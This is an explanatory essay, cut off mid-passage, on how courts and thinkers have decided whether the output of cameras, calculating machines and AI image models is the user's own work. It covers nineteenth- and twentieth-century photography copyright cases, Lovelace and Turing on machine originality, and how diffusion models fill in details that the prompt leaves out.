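# Tool or Agent: How Courts, Philosophers and Makers Decide Whose Work a Machine's Output Is

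## What it means for an output to be the user's own

Since the mid-nineteenth century, people have made pictures, texts, music and inventions with cameras, then computer programs and now AI models. Courts, philosophers and users have had to decide how much of the result is the user's work. Here, a device is any camera, machine, program or AI model involved in making something, and the output is the resulting picture, text, music, code or invention.

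Suppose a person types "a wedding cake" into an AI image model, and the picture shows a tall, white, tiered cake, though the person mentioned none of those features. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), a paper on evaluating image models, uses this example and another in which "a doctor" comes out as a man in a white coat. The cake is partly the person's doing, since without the request there would be no picture. Are the tiers the person's doing too, and what test would settle that?

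### Control, foreseeability and intervention

Most answers rest on one or more of these criteria:

- Control criterion: an output is the user's to the extent that its features depend on the user's choices, so that other choices would have given other features.
- Foreseeability criterion: an output is the user's to the extent that the user could tell beforehand what it would be like.
- Intervention criterion: an output is the user's to the extent that the user could, and did, step in to change it while it was being made or afterwards.

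A skilled draughtsman working with a pencil in good light controls the lines, knows what the drawing will look like and can correct it along the way, so nobody doubts that the drawing is the draughtsman's own. In other cases, a person has only some of these abilities. Someone who draws a face in the dark controls the lines, because moving the hand differently would produce different lines, but can't tell what the face will look like or see what needs correcting. Someone who throws a die loaded to fall on six knows the result beforehand but can't change it by throwing differently. A self-playing piano takes its notes from a punched paper roll and has a lever for the tempo. Someone who has never heard the roll can slow the music down as it plays, but doesn't know what comes next and can't change the notes.

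The lever does give the listener control over the tempo. Any intervention that works is a choice on which some feature depends, so it always gives control of that feature, though it may give control of nothing else. The definitions include the words "to the extent" because they apply to each feature separately, so the tempo can be the listener's while the melody is the composer's.

A fair die is a harder case for the control criterion. Throwing it a little harder can change the number that comes up, so the result depends on what the thrower does, but the thrower cannot deliberately get a four. If dependence were enough, the thrower would count as controlling the result, so a sensible reading of the criterion counts only choices that a user can make to produce a particular feature. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) quotes a similar comment from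 the Kernochan Center, a centre for law and the arts, that some randomness does not eliminate authorship, but the would-be author "must be able to constrain or channel" what the program does.

Defaults raise a further difficulty. If the person had typed "a blue wedding cake", the cake would probably have come out blue, so in a sense it is white because the person didn't specify a color. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of systems in which people and AI make things together, calls this arrangement "default and edit". The system supplies a value for whatever the user left open, and the value stands unless the user changes it. In one such system, a user adds a sound to a three-dimensional audio scene by voice, and defaults set its volume and position. A user who knows the default and leaves it alone has a fair claim to have chosen it, but one who never noticed there was a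 choice has very little claim, even though both get the same output.

Writers on copyright disagree about which criterion should decide whether an output is the user's own. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Can Machines Be Authors* (2019) argues that automated decision-making adds "unpredictability—but not randomness", which breaks the causal link between a person and the output. The drawing made in the dark counts against this, since an unforeseen line still comes from the hand that drew it. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that the degree of human control matters, rather than predictability as such. That seems closer to the truth, though the two are less separate than the Office's wording suggests, because a person who can predict nothing about how a device will respond cannot direct it toward a particular result.

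### Plans, forms and accidents

Copyright lawyers often analyze authorship in terms of conception (forming the plan of a work) and execution (carrying out that plan in a material form). In their 2019 article *Authors and Machines*, the legal scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue that an author must do both. By conception they mean a creative plan much more detailed than a general idea of the work. Other people may do the execution, provided the author controls how they do it. For example, a welder who builds a monumental sculpture from an artist's model is not its author.

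Their example of a plan that falls short is the Little Prince's order to a stranded aviator in Saint-Exupéry's story, "Draw me a sheep!" The boy is not the author of the drawing. He might have shared authorship with the aviator if he had specified the colour, length and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and the openness of the eyes. He would have been sole author only if the aviator had made no expressive choices, which is hardly possible in a drawing by hand. Someone who types "a wedding cake" is in roughly the same position as the boy.

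A person can plan a work without picturing the result. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that a nature photographer who leaves a camera on a timer has planned a series of steps, including the choice of place, lens and interval, and is the author of whatever the camera captures. On their account, a user can therefore conceive a work without meeting the foreseeability criterion.

Copyright law separates a work's idea, which anyone can use, from its expression, the particular form given to that idea, which someone can own. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between conception and execution, but those are stages in making a work, whereas idea and expression are aspects of the work itself. A sufficiently detailed plan already contains expression. "A sheep" is an idea, while an exact arrangement of its curls may be expression before anyone has drawn it. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court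 used these terms to state the requirement for authorship, describing the author as the person "who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the U.S. Copyright Office the example of a visitor who walks into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds one. The visitor had the idea before going in, but someone else painted the picture, and finding it does not make the visitor its author. The image model's user also started with an idea, but the three typed words did little to determine how it was expressed in the sugar flowers, the light and the camera angle. Longer prompts determine more, but whether they can ever determine enough to make the user the author is disputed in American law.

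Adoption means accepting as one's own a result that one did not plan, as when a user likes an unexpected detail in a picture and keeps it. In the standard example, from Plutarch, a painter furious at failing to paint the foam on a horse's mouth threw a sponge at the picture and got the effect he wanted. Ginsburg and Budiardjo treat adoption as a late change of plan, in which the author revises the conception of the work to include the accident. They argue that it can make up for a missing plan but not for missing execution. The painter meets the execution requirement because he threw the sponge. A police officer who searches hours of security footage and finds a good likeness of a suspect did nothing to make the image, so on this view choosing it does not make the officer its author.

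So the user who keeps the white cake resembles either the painter or the police officer, depending on whether typing a prompt counts as taking part in the execution. Whether it counts depends on what happens between the prompt and the picture.

### From prompt and seed to picture

Many image models are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to existing pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, like the static on an old television, and gives it to the network together with the prompt, which is the user's instruction to the model, usually in words. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the step repeats, often a few dozen times, until a picture remains. The program computes the starting noise from a number called the seed. Everything afterwards can be plain arithmetic,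 so the same program, prompt and seed normally give the same picture. But the arithmetic involves billions of numerical values, too many for any user to work through mentally, and no user can tell from the number 123 whether the picture will have roses on the cake or ribbons. The user has to run the program to find out, and can then reproduce the picture at will.

Details that the user never mentioned can enter at several points. Some systems rewrite the prompt before the network receives it. The rewriting instructions in *Lens* (2026), a paper on an image model of the same name, allow "reasonable visual details" but no important new objects. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant first decides whether to ask the user a question, then writes a full description, using "the most likely choice" for anything visually important that is still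 undecided. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the noise also strongly influences colours and poses, whatever the prompt, so a lion and a cat made from the same seed often have similar layouts.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied how details of a picture develop as an image network generates it, including details the prompt leaves out. In one of their examples, the prompt is "capital letter a" and the letter comes out dark green. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image network's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Answers about things named in the prompt were about equally accurate at all three steps, while answers about things the prompt left out tended to improve at later steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint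 were already fairly readable at step 6, but textures, clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. With a fixed seed, the letter's colour was determined from the start. Even so, the user's words and the unrequested details leave different traces in the network's activity, and the green came from the network and the noise, not from a choice the user made about colour.

Even the repeatability has limits, because companies that run image models process requests in batches to save computing time, and this can change the pictures. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same prompts and seeds, or just the same prompts where a model used no seed, and compared pictures made alone with pictures made in a batch. Exact reruns matched to the last bit, but nearly every picture changed between the two conditions. On a scale where 1 means identical,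 average similarity fell as low as 0.229 for one model, while another gave identical pictures in two of its three number formats. The likely cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order changes with the size of the batch. Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals, though one scoreboard came out with the wrong digits. Many of the prompts asked for fine stripes and grids, where tiny numerical differences show most, so a picture of an ordinary cake might vary less. Still, a feature of the output can depend on how busy the company's computers were, which the user doesn't choose.

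### Ownership, credit, blame and safety

Suppose a bakery uses the cake picture in an advertisement. Whether the bakery can stop a rival from copying the picture is a question of ownership, and whose name belongs under it is a question of credit. If customers order the cake and the bakery can't make anything like it, there is also a question of blame. Whether the image model is safe is a different kind of question, because it concerns what the model may do for any user, and a single picture can't settle that.

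These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. The bakery may own no copyright in the picture and still have to answer for an advertisement that misled its customers. A ghostwriter does the writing and gives up the credit. The U.S. Copyright Office separated ownership from liability when it divided up its work on AI. In its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it assigned the training of AI models, and any related liability, to a later part.

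In *Big Tech is wrong*, the philosopher Moruzzi ties authorship to agency, responsibility and expression, and concludes that today's AI systems cannot be authors because they have none of these. This is a good reason not to call a machine an author, but it doesn't settle how much of the output is the user's, because a person can be fully responsible for publishing a picture and have determined almost nothing in it.

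### Three senses of "agent"

In the broadest sense, an agent is someone who acts, and philosophers usually add that the agent acts on purpose. Older writers used the word more loosely. A French treatise of 1879 records the objection that light, "a splendid but independent agent", does everything in photography while the photographer stands by.

In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and the agent's acts count as the principal's. American copyright law treats some helpers similarly. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a man who had directed a printer in specific detail was the author of the resulting map, though the printer had prepared it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo extend the comparison to computers and describe even the most advanced machines as little more than "faithful agents" of the people who design or use them.

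AI researchers use the word "agent" for a system that pursues goals. The image system in *T2I-Copilot* (2025) consists of several such agents. It detects ambiguities, such as whether "mustang" means the car or the horse, and either resolves them itself or asks the user. One of its agents judges the finished picture and suggests improvements.

The legal and AI senses of "agent" have nearly opposite consequences for the user. If a device is like a legal agent, the user has a stronger claim to its output. If it is an agent in the AI sense, it has selected some of the means and perhaps some of the output's features, so the user's share seems smaller. One program can fit both descriptions. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, draw a related distinction between tool AI, which presents options and leaves a person to act, and agent AI, which works out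 what to do and does it. Their distinction depends mainly on what the system does. The U.S. Copyright Office also separates a tool from a stand-in for human creativity, but it does so by how a person uses the system, so the same model can be a tool in one use and a stand-in in another.

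## Who makes a photograph: courts from 1862 to 1921

The inventors of photography credited nature with the pictures. In 1839 William Henry Fox Talbot, who developed one of the first processes in England, announced it as a way to make natural objects "delineate themselves without the aid of the artist's pencil". His French rival, Louis Daguerre, had told investors the year before that the daguerreotype gave nature the power to reproduce herself. The law professor Christine Haight Farley argues in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright’s Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004) that early photographers had good reason to talk this way, because their customers valued photographs as records, and a record is less trustworthy if it reflects someone's choices. In 1882 a Georgia court considering a photograph as evidence said it could think of no more truthful witness than the sun.

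This modesty became a problem once photographers could sell copies. A daguerreotype was a single metal plate, so nobody worried about piracy. But a negative could yield many paper prints, and by the 1860s studios were selling celebrity portraits by the thousand while rivals copied them. Only copyright could stop the copying, and only an author could have copyright, so a trade that had credited nature with its pictures now had to show that photographers made them.

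### France and Britain in 1862

The Paris studio of Mayer and Pierson sold portraits of two statesmen, Cavour of Piedmont and Palmerston of Britain. In 1861 it sued competitors who had reproduced and sold them. The French statute on artistic property dated from 1793, decades before photography, and listed writers, composers, painters and draughtsmen. According to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2011), the studio's lawyer rested his whole case on whether photography was an art. The studio lost at first but won on appeal in 1862, when the judges held that a photograph could, to some degree, be a product of the mind, because the photographer chose the viewpoint, the light, the pose and the costumes.

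The judges also wrote that such choices give a photograph the imprint of its maker's personality. A court in Bordeaux had used the same phrase in 1861 in a dispute over news dispatches, as Rideau (2008) notes in *Commentary on the Court of Cassation on telegraphic news (1861)*. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, let the photography ruling stand in November 1862, but it treated whether a given portrait was a product of the mind as a question of fact, which lower courts had to decide case by case. That same month, the painter Ingres and other well-known artists signed a petition against classing photography as art. But in 1898 Santini de Riols reported in *La photographie devant les tribunaux*, a collection of judgments for photographers, that French courts had firmly placed photography among the fine arts.

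In Britain, Parliament settled the matter by statute, and on different grounds. In the debates, described in *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* (Deazley, 2008), a member named Lewis objected that photography was "not a fine art, but a mechanical process". The Solicitor General, Roundell Palmer, partly agreed, but defended the bill by citing the money and labour that photographers had spent on journeys to the Crimea, Syria and Egypt. That is an argument for rewarding investment, and it would apply equally to someone who paid for such a journey without going on it.

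In the House of Lords, Earl Stanhope asked how anyone could tell a copy of a photograph from a second original, since two people could photograph the Colosseum from the same spot. The Lord Chancellor, Richard Bethell, answered that two people would hardly ever have exactly the same light and position. His answer shows how to detect copying, but it doesn't show that the photographer is responsible for the differences, since a passing cloud would also make two photographs differ.

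The Act protected "original" photographs for the author's life plus seven years. Deazley explains that the word "original" was meant to stop painters from selling a picture and then reducing its value by selling repetitions of it, and had little to do with creativity. The Act did not define the author of a photograph, which mattered once studios employed staff.

### The Australian cricketers

The Court of Appeal's *Nottage v Jackson* (1883) concerned a photograph of the touring Australian cricket team. The plaintiffs, who owned a photographic business in London, arranged the photograph with the team's captain and sent an artist they employed to a country town to take it. The negative came back to London, where the firm made and sold the prints. The owners registered the photograph with themselves as its authors and sued a photographer named Jackson for allegedly pirating it.

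According to a New Zealand Herald report that September, the trial judge, Mr Justice Field, held that the author was the man who had actually taken the negative. The owners had therefore registered the wrong author, and their claim failed. They appealed and lost again, with costs.

The three appeal judges each described an author differently, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted all three a few months later in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Brett, who presided, looked for the person who came as near as anyone could to causing the picture, "the man who is the effective cause". This was whoever had supervised the arrangement and put the people in position. Cotton spoke of an "inventive or master mind", and Bowen of the man who gives effect to an idea, fancy or imagination.

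The owners were a cause of the photograph, since nobody would have taken it without them. But they weren't there and, by Farley's account, gave no directions, so they didn't determine how the cricketers stood or where the camera was. They were in much the same position as someone who types "a wedding cake" and leaves the rest to the image model. "Effective cause" therefore means something close to control over the picture's features, which a person doesn't get just by paying for the work.

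The judges' descriptions can fit different people. Field asked who took the negative, and Brett asked who placed the sitters. One employee apparently did both, so the court didn't need to choose. If an owner had gone along and arranged the players while the employee worked the camera, Brett's test would have favoured the owner and Field's the employee.

The same uncertainty came up in Parliament on 6 August 1883, when a member, Mr Macfarlane, questioned the Attorney General, Sir Henry James. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Macfarlane understood the ruling to give copyright only to "the operator or person who 'placed the people in position'". He complained that it would permit wholesale piracy and that studio owners could no longer employ paid staff without forfeiting their copyright, and he asked whether the government would change the law. James had seen only a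 newspaper report and said that nothing could happen that session in any case. Macfarlane then asked whether the ruling invalidated the copyright in every photograph taken so far, and James replied that he hadn't had time to form a judgment.

Macfarlane exaggerated the danger for future work. The 1862 Act let authors assign their copyright by written agreement, so a studio could register its operator as the author and acquire the rights. Older photographs were a more serious problem, because many studios had presumably registered them in the studio owner's name. In the Copyright Act 1911, Parliament avoided the question of who caused the picture by making whoever owned the negative when it was made the photograph's author, even if that person had never seen the sitters.

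### Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

The leading American case began in January 1882, when Oscar Wilde, then on a lecture tour, sat for Napoleon Sarony, a celebrity photographer in New York. Sarony registered one picture as "Oscar Wilde No. 18". It shows Wilde on a settee among tapestries and fur, leaning forward with his head on one hand and a small book in the other. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed copies, and the trial court awarded damages for 85,000 of them. *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)* (Ginsburg, 2020), a collection of documents on the case, includes a copy that carries the compliments of Ehrich Brothers, a New York store.

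The company argued that Congress had no power to add photographs to the copyright statute, as it had done in 1865. The Constitution allows Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors", and the company said a photograph was neither a writing nor the work of an author. In *Sarony v. Borrow-Giles Lithographic Co* (1883), the trial judge in the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York thought the point doubtful. He upheld the statute because a court should not strike down an act of Congress unless it is invalid beyond reasonable doubt, which left the Supreme Court to settle whether a photograph could be an author's writing.

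The company conceded that photography involved a great deal of ingenuity, but credited it to the people who had discovered the effect of light on a prepared plate or improved the chemicals and machinery, and who might deserve patents. It called the photographer's own part "merely mechanical", the manual work of transferring an existing object's appearance to a plate, and said the chief merit of the result was its accuracy. Subotnik (2016), in *The Author Was Not an Author*, quotes two further arguments from the company's brief. The first was that the sun was the true author. The second was that the portrait sold because Wilde was famous, and that nobody would buy a picture of an unknown labourer in the same pose. Wilde's fame explains the price of the portrait but has no bearing on who determined what it looked like.

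The U.S. Supreme Court began with the word "writings". The first Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790, and a later one added prints in 1802. Many of the men who passed these laws had helped to write the Constitution, so they must have understood "writings" to include more than books. The Court concluded that the word covers every form in which authors visibly express their ideas. It adopted a dictionary definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". The Constitution therefore allowed copyright in photographs, so far as they represent the author's original intellectual conceptions. The protection of maps also weakens the company's point about accuracy, since people value maps for their accuracy too, but the justices did not pursue this argument.

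The Court left open whether a snapshot has an author. It said the claim that the process is merely mechanical might be true of "the ordinary production of a photograph", and that in that case copyright would give no protection, but it added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing."

Sarony therefore had to show that this photograph was different. Patent officials examine an invention before they grant a patent, but at the time an applicant for copyright only had to deposit copies and a title page. The Court held that this made it more important for a copyright owner to prove originality when someone disputed it. Sarony had done so at trial, where the court found that he made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception". It found that he gave that conception visible form by posing Wilde, selecting and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, arranging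 the light and shade, and "suggesting and evoking the desired expression".

Most items on this list easily meet the control criterion. A different pose or a lamp moved across the room would have changed the photograph, and Sarony could deliberately choose between such alternatives. Wilde's expression is a less certain case, because Sarony could only suggest it and Wilde had to produce it.

Everything on the list happened before the exposure, which Farley regards as the most important feature of the decision. The justices said nothing about framing, focus, the moment of exposure, retouching or the choice among negatives, although photographers at the time made all these choices. On Farley's reading, this omission let the law treat Sarony as an artist while still treating the camera as free of human influence, so that courts could go on trusting photographs as evidence. The decision did have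 this effect, but it is harder to establish that the justices intended it. The trial court's finding repeats the account in Sarony's brief, and Sarony did not mention the camera work or retouching, so the justices may simply have relied on the account they were given.

### If the assistants did the work

Sarony probably did not operate the camera. Subotnik and Farley both identify the likely operator as Benjamin Richardson, a cameraman Sarony regularly employed. Farley found no evidence that Sarony instructed Richardson on technical choices. Richardson would therefore be the author under Field's test in the cricketers' case, but Sarony would be the author under Brett's. The American justices cited the English case in Sarony's favour without addressing this difference, since neither side had claimed that anyone but Sarony was the author.

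Does Richardson's role undermine the decision? Farley suggests that the operator might deserve credit even for Wilde's expression, because he chose when to open the shutter. But Farley reports that exposures could last up to a minute, and that Sarony used a mechanical device to hold sitters in position. An operator has little chance to catch a fleeting look when the sitter must stay still that long, so timing mattered less than in a snapshot. Framing and distance are better candidates for Richardson's own contribution. If he chose them by his own taste, they were his, while the pose and draperies were still Sarony's. If he set up the camera as Sarony required, he was more like the welder who builds a sculpture from an artist's model.

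The objection is more serious if assistants also staged the scene. Sarony's studio filled a building on Union Square and contained an Egyptian mummy, suits of armour and a stuffed crocodile, so an employee could have chosen the furs and set the light while Sarony talked to the guest. There is no evidence that this happened with Wilde, but the finding that Sarony arranged everything himself was never seriously tested, because nobody in the case had an interest in disputing it on an assistant's behalf. If an assistant had arranged the scene unprompted, Sarony would have been in the position of the London studio owners, providing the premises and the wages, and none of the features on the Court's list would have depended on his choices.

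This possibility casts more doubt on the Court's result than on its reasoning, because the same test would credit the assistant if the assistant had done what the Court required of a photograph's author. The U.S. Copyright Act of 1909 later made the point less important for ownership by counting an employer as the author of work made for hire. That rule determines who owns a studio's picture, but it leaves open who decided what is in it.

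Wilde was the other possible contributor. During the appeal, the *New York Times* ran a piece headlined "Did Sarony Invent Oscar Wilde?" Farley doubts that such a careful performer would have submitted to a photographer's whims. Resting his head on his hand was already Wilde's trademark. Subotnik replies that Sarony probably didn't make the furniture either, so a picture doesn't gain a second author just because something in it came from elsewhere. But Wilde, unlike the furniture, could choose his own pose. The question did not arise in practice because Wilde had sold Sarony the exclusive right to make and sell the portraits.

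It arose soon afterwards in cases that the photographer Benjamin Falk brought against copyists. In an 1891 case, Falk had posed an actress with her child, and the child, without direction, put a finger in the mother's mouth. The court still called Falk the author, because he had placed the pair and used a professional eye to capture that pose. This is a case of adoption, but Falk, unlike the police officer searching security footage, had also arranged the rest of the scene.

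In 1893 another court considered Falk's portrait of the actress Julia Marlowe, who had arrived with her own costumes and posed in her own stage roles. The judge admitted that it was impossible to say how much of the artistry was hers. He decided for Falk partly because Marlowe could not have known by herself how far to turn for the light to fall well on her face and figure. Falk, unlike her, could see the effect and direct her.

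### From staging to personal influence

The Sarony list was harder to apply to photographs that nobody had staged. Farley observes that courts tended to recite it anyway, often awkwardly. In 1916 a federal court in New York protected a photograph of a building, which no photographer could have posed, citing light, shade and position.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Company* (1903) made the search for artistic choices seem less necessary. The case concerned circus posters, including one of a family of trick cyclists, and the lower courts had thought mere advertisements unworthy of copyright. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. He warned that it would be dangerous for people trained only in law to judge the worth of pictures, since they might have rejected Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings at first sight. He also thought the posters could be protected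 even if they showed real people, just as a portrait by Velázquez does not become common property because other painters could try the same face.

Holmes found the necessary originality in the maker's individuality. "Personality always contains something unique", he wrote, and he thought it showed even in handwriting and in very modest art. Sarony had needed to prove that he made a series of decisions, but handwriting is distinctive without the writer deciding to make it so. Holmes said little about whose personality was in the posters. Employees had designed them, and he accepted that the designs belonged to the firm that paid for them, a result the London studio owners had failed to get.

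Judge Learned Hand applied this to photographs in *Jewelers' Circular Publishing Company v. Keystone Publishing Company* (1921). The case was about a directory of jewellers' trademarks, which a rival publisher had used in preparing its own. Some of the illustrations derived from photographs of the marks. Hand took up the question the Supreme Court had left undecided in 1884. He wrote that no photograph, however simple, can escape "the personal influence of the author", and that no two will be absolutely alike. He added that the 1909 statute listed photographs without requiring any particular degree of personality, and that doubts about whether the Constitution covered all photographs were overstrained.

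Hand's first reason is incomplete because influence can be accidental. Someone who photographs a trademark influences the result at least by where they stand, but two photographs can also differ because of the plate or the weather. Bethell's remark in 1862 that no two photographs would match was a sound answer to Stanhope's worry about detecting copies. Hand used a similar observation as a sign of authorship, which requires more. An influence that the photographer couldn't use to produce a particular feature would not count as control, just as someone who throws a fair die influences the roll but doesn't control the number.

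A federal appeals court returned to particular features in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008). Meshwerks helped make computer models of Toyota's vehicles for the carmaker's advertising contractors. Its workers covered each vehicle with a grid of tape and measured the intersections with a mechanical arm linked to a computer. Software turned the measurements into a rough wire frame. The workers then corrected the frame by hand, which took 80 to 100 hours per vehicle and, according to Meshwerks, accounted for about 90 percent of the final data points. Meshwerks sued for infringement when the models appeared in more advertising than it had agreed to.

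Judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, compared the models with photographs and drew on Sarony. In his account, a photographer's copyright covers the pose, background, lighting and shading so far as they reflect the photographer's decisions, because those elements originate with the photographer. It does not cover Wilde's face. The Meshwerks models had no background, lighting or colour and showed only the shape of the vehicles, which came from Toyota, so they had no copyright despite the skilled work that went into them.

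The case also shows that the control criterion is not enough on its own. The workers could have changed the model by placing any point elsewhere, so its features depended on their choices. But they used this control to make the model match the car, as a skilled forger does when copying a painting. To decide whether a feature originated with someone, a court has to ask both whether that person could have made it differently and whether they took it from something that already existed.

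### Which criteria the courts applied

None of these courts used the names of the three criteria, so the classification below follows the facts that each treated as decisive.

| Decision | What counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Pierson (1862) | Choice of viewpoint, light, pose and costume | Control |
| *Nottage v Jackson* (1883) | Taking the negative, for the trial judge; arranging the sitters, for Brett on appeal | Control, which Brett made explicit |
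| *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) | A mental conception carried out through pose, costume, light and expression | Control, with some foreseeability |
| *Bleistein* (1903) | The maker's individuality, even in modest work | None of the three directly |
| *Jewelers' Circular* (1921) | Any personal influence on the picture | Control in a very weak form |
| *Meshwerks* (2008) | Features that originated with the maker | Control, excluding copied features |

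The courts touched on foreseeability only indirectly, in the phrase about Sarony's "original mental conception". A studio photographer could arrange the sitter and look at the image on the camera's glass screen before exposing the plate, so photographers usually had both control and foresight. The courts did not need to decide which mattered more.

Intervention during or after the exposure decided none of these cases, but it did matter in another French case of the 1860s. A Paris court held that a photographic copy of a picture or portrait might not be a work of art in itself, but that a draughtsman's substantial retouching of the negative made it one. Sarony was also a skilled retoucher, and he registered only eleven of the twenty-seven photographs he took of Wilde that day, but he relied on neither fact in court. Farley suggests that he may have regarded retouching as cheating.

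## Machines that compute and the claim that they originate nothing, 1843 to 1995

Unlike studio photographers, people who use a calculating machine usually can't see the result beforehand, even if they wrote every instruction themselves. Writers have argued since the 1840s about what this gap between control and foresight means for the machine and its user.

### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

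In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English in 1843 and, working closely with Babbage, added long notes.

Punched cards were to control the engine, as they controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. The cards fixed the operations, such as adding or multiplying, and the user supplied the numbers separately. In the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what such a machine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a truth that nobody had yet found.

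She accepted that the person giving the orders might not know what the result would be. She explained that people had to know the series of operations to get an answer from the engine, but nobody needed to have carried them out before. One of her examples was the Moon's orbit. Three astronomers' calculations had produced about 295 numbers describing disturbances in it. Only 101 agreed exactly, and fourteen differed even in sign. She thought the engine would remove such errors of calculation.

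She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them. This could give results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted it would be more than a philosophical amusement. She suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical sounds as operations.

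Lovelace's claim is about where the instructions come from, and it allows for results that nobody foresaw. She didn't discuss who would own the music or deserve credit for it. If the engine originates nothing, the obvious candidate is whoever worked out the cards, who may not be the person running them. The control criterion leads to a similar answer, since different cards would have produced different music. Under the foreseeability criterion, the composition might be nobody's work if nobody foresaw it.

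### The Eureka

In 1845, Londoners could pay a shilling to watch a machine compose Latin verse at the Egyptian Hall in Piccadilly. John Clark, who had run a printing firm in Somerset, had spent thirteen years building the machine, called the Eureka. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) describes how it works.

The machine contains six wooden drums, one for each word of a line. Rows of stiff wires project from each drum, and each row spells one word. Above the drums hang 47 wooden staves, each with the alphabet written down its front. When the operator moves a lever, the staves fall until they rest on the wires. A long wire stops a stave at an early letter, while a short one lets it fall further, so the line appears letter by letter in a row of small windows. A weight-driven catch then spins each drum, and a roller stops it at another row of wires, ready for the next line. The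 cycle takes about a minute.

The words always come in the order adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun, adjective. Clark chose words whose syllables fit the hexameter, the metre of Latin epic, so apart from a few slips any combination would scan. One line, "Impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala", means roughly that wicked words at home connect evil crimes. The drums hold 15, 16, 16, 18, 19 and 20 different words, so there are 26,265,600 possible lines. At one a minute, the machine would have to run continuously for about fifty years to show them all. Clark had selected every word, but he can't have read more than a small fraction of the lines.

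P. A. Nuttall, a correspondent of the magazine *The Athenaeum*, wrote that any schoolboy could get the same result by writing words on slips of paper, sorting them into six piles and drawing one from each. Clark replied that his machine composed from separate letters. This did make the machine more adaptable, because changing the lengths of the wires would give new words. But his reply doesn't answer Nuttall's objection for the exhibited verses, since all their words were already on the drums.

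Clark called the instant at which the drums determined the next line the "Moment of Conception", when the line was "conceived in the mind of the machine". He added "if the expression be allowable", and conceded that the machine had no volition, intention or consciousness of its own existence. Conception in Ginsburg and Budiardjo's sense requires a creative plan, which the drums lacked. Clark had a plan, at least for the process, much like the photographer who leaves a camera on a timer.

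Clark controlled which lines were possible, but not which of them appeared. He determined the vocabulary, grammar and metre, though he had taken the grammar, the gloomy tone and some of the words from a booklet of verse-making tables that John Peter published in 1677. The spin of each drum varied with friction and temperature, so neither Clark nor a visitor pulling the lever could have obtained the pairing of "wicked" with "words" on purpose.

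### Turing's surprises

Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in a paper on whether machines can think, under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection". He thought she had no evidence that a machine could originate anything. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine could originate something, the Analytical Engine could too, given a suitable program.

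Turing then considered the objection that a machine never does anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He preferred a version of the objection that he could test against experience, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he wrote. This was usually because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly, perhaps assuming that the voltage at two points would be the same, and had forgotten the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

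Turing expected a critic to answer that his surprise at a machine's output came from his own creative act and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised requires as much of a creative act whether the source is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". If the observer's contribution is a reason to deny the machine credit, it applies equally to human authors. He traced the critic's view to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

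Turing's reply defeats the critic's argument, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves the credit. His list includes a book, and when a book surprises its readers, they credit whoever wrote it. His voltage example is weaker still, because a person can also be surprised when a badly built shelf falls. Surprise shows that someone failed to foresee a result, but not whether the result originated with the machine, its programmer or nobody.

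Turing made a better argument later in the paper, where he proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, partly with signals that worked like rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so Turing thought it seemed strange to say that a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do". He pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace had not written "only". But she did imagine that the people preparing the cards would know the instructions for the task, while a teacher may know how to get a machine to do something without knowing instructions for doing it.

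### A sequence that only looks random

Turing also described computers with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the number. He noted that an observer normally can't tell whether a machine has one, because a program can get a similar effect by taking its choices from the digits of π. Programmers call such calculated numbers pseudo-random, and a very small rule is enough to produce some. Multiply a number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder:

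x(next) = (5x + 3) mod 16

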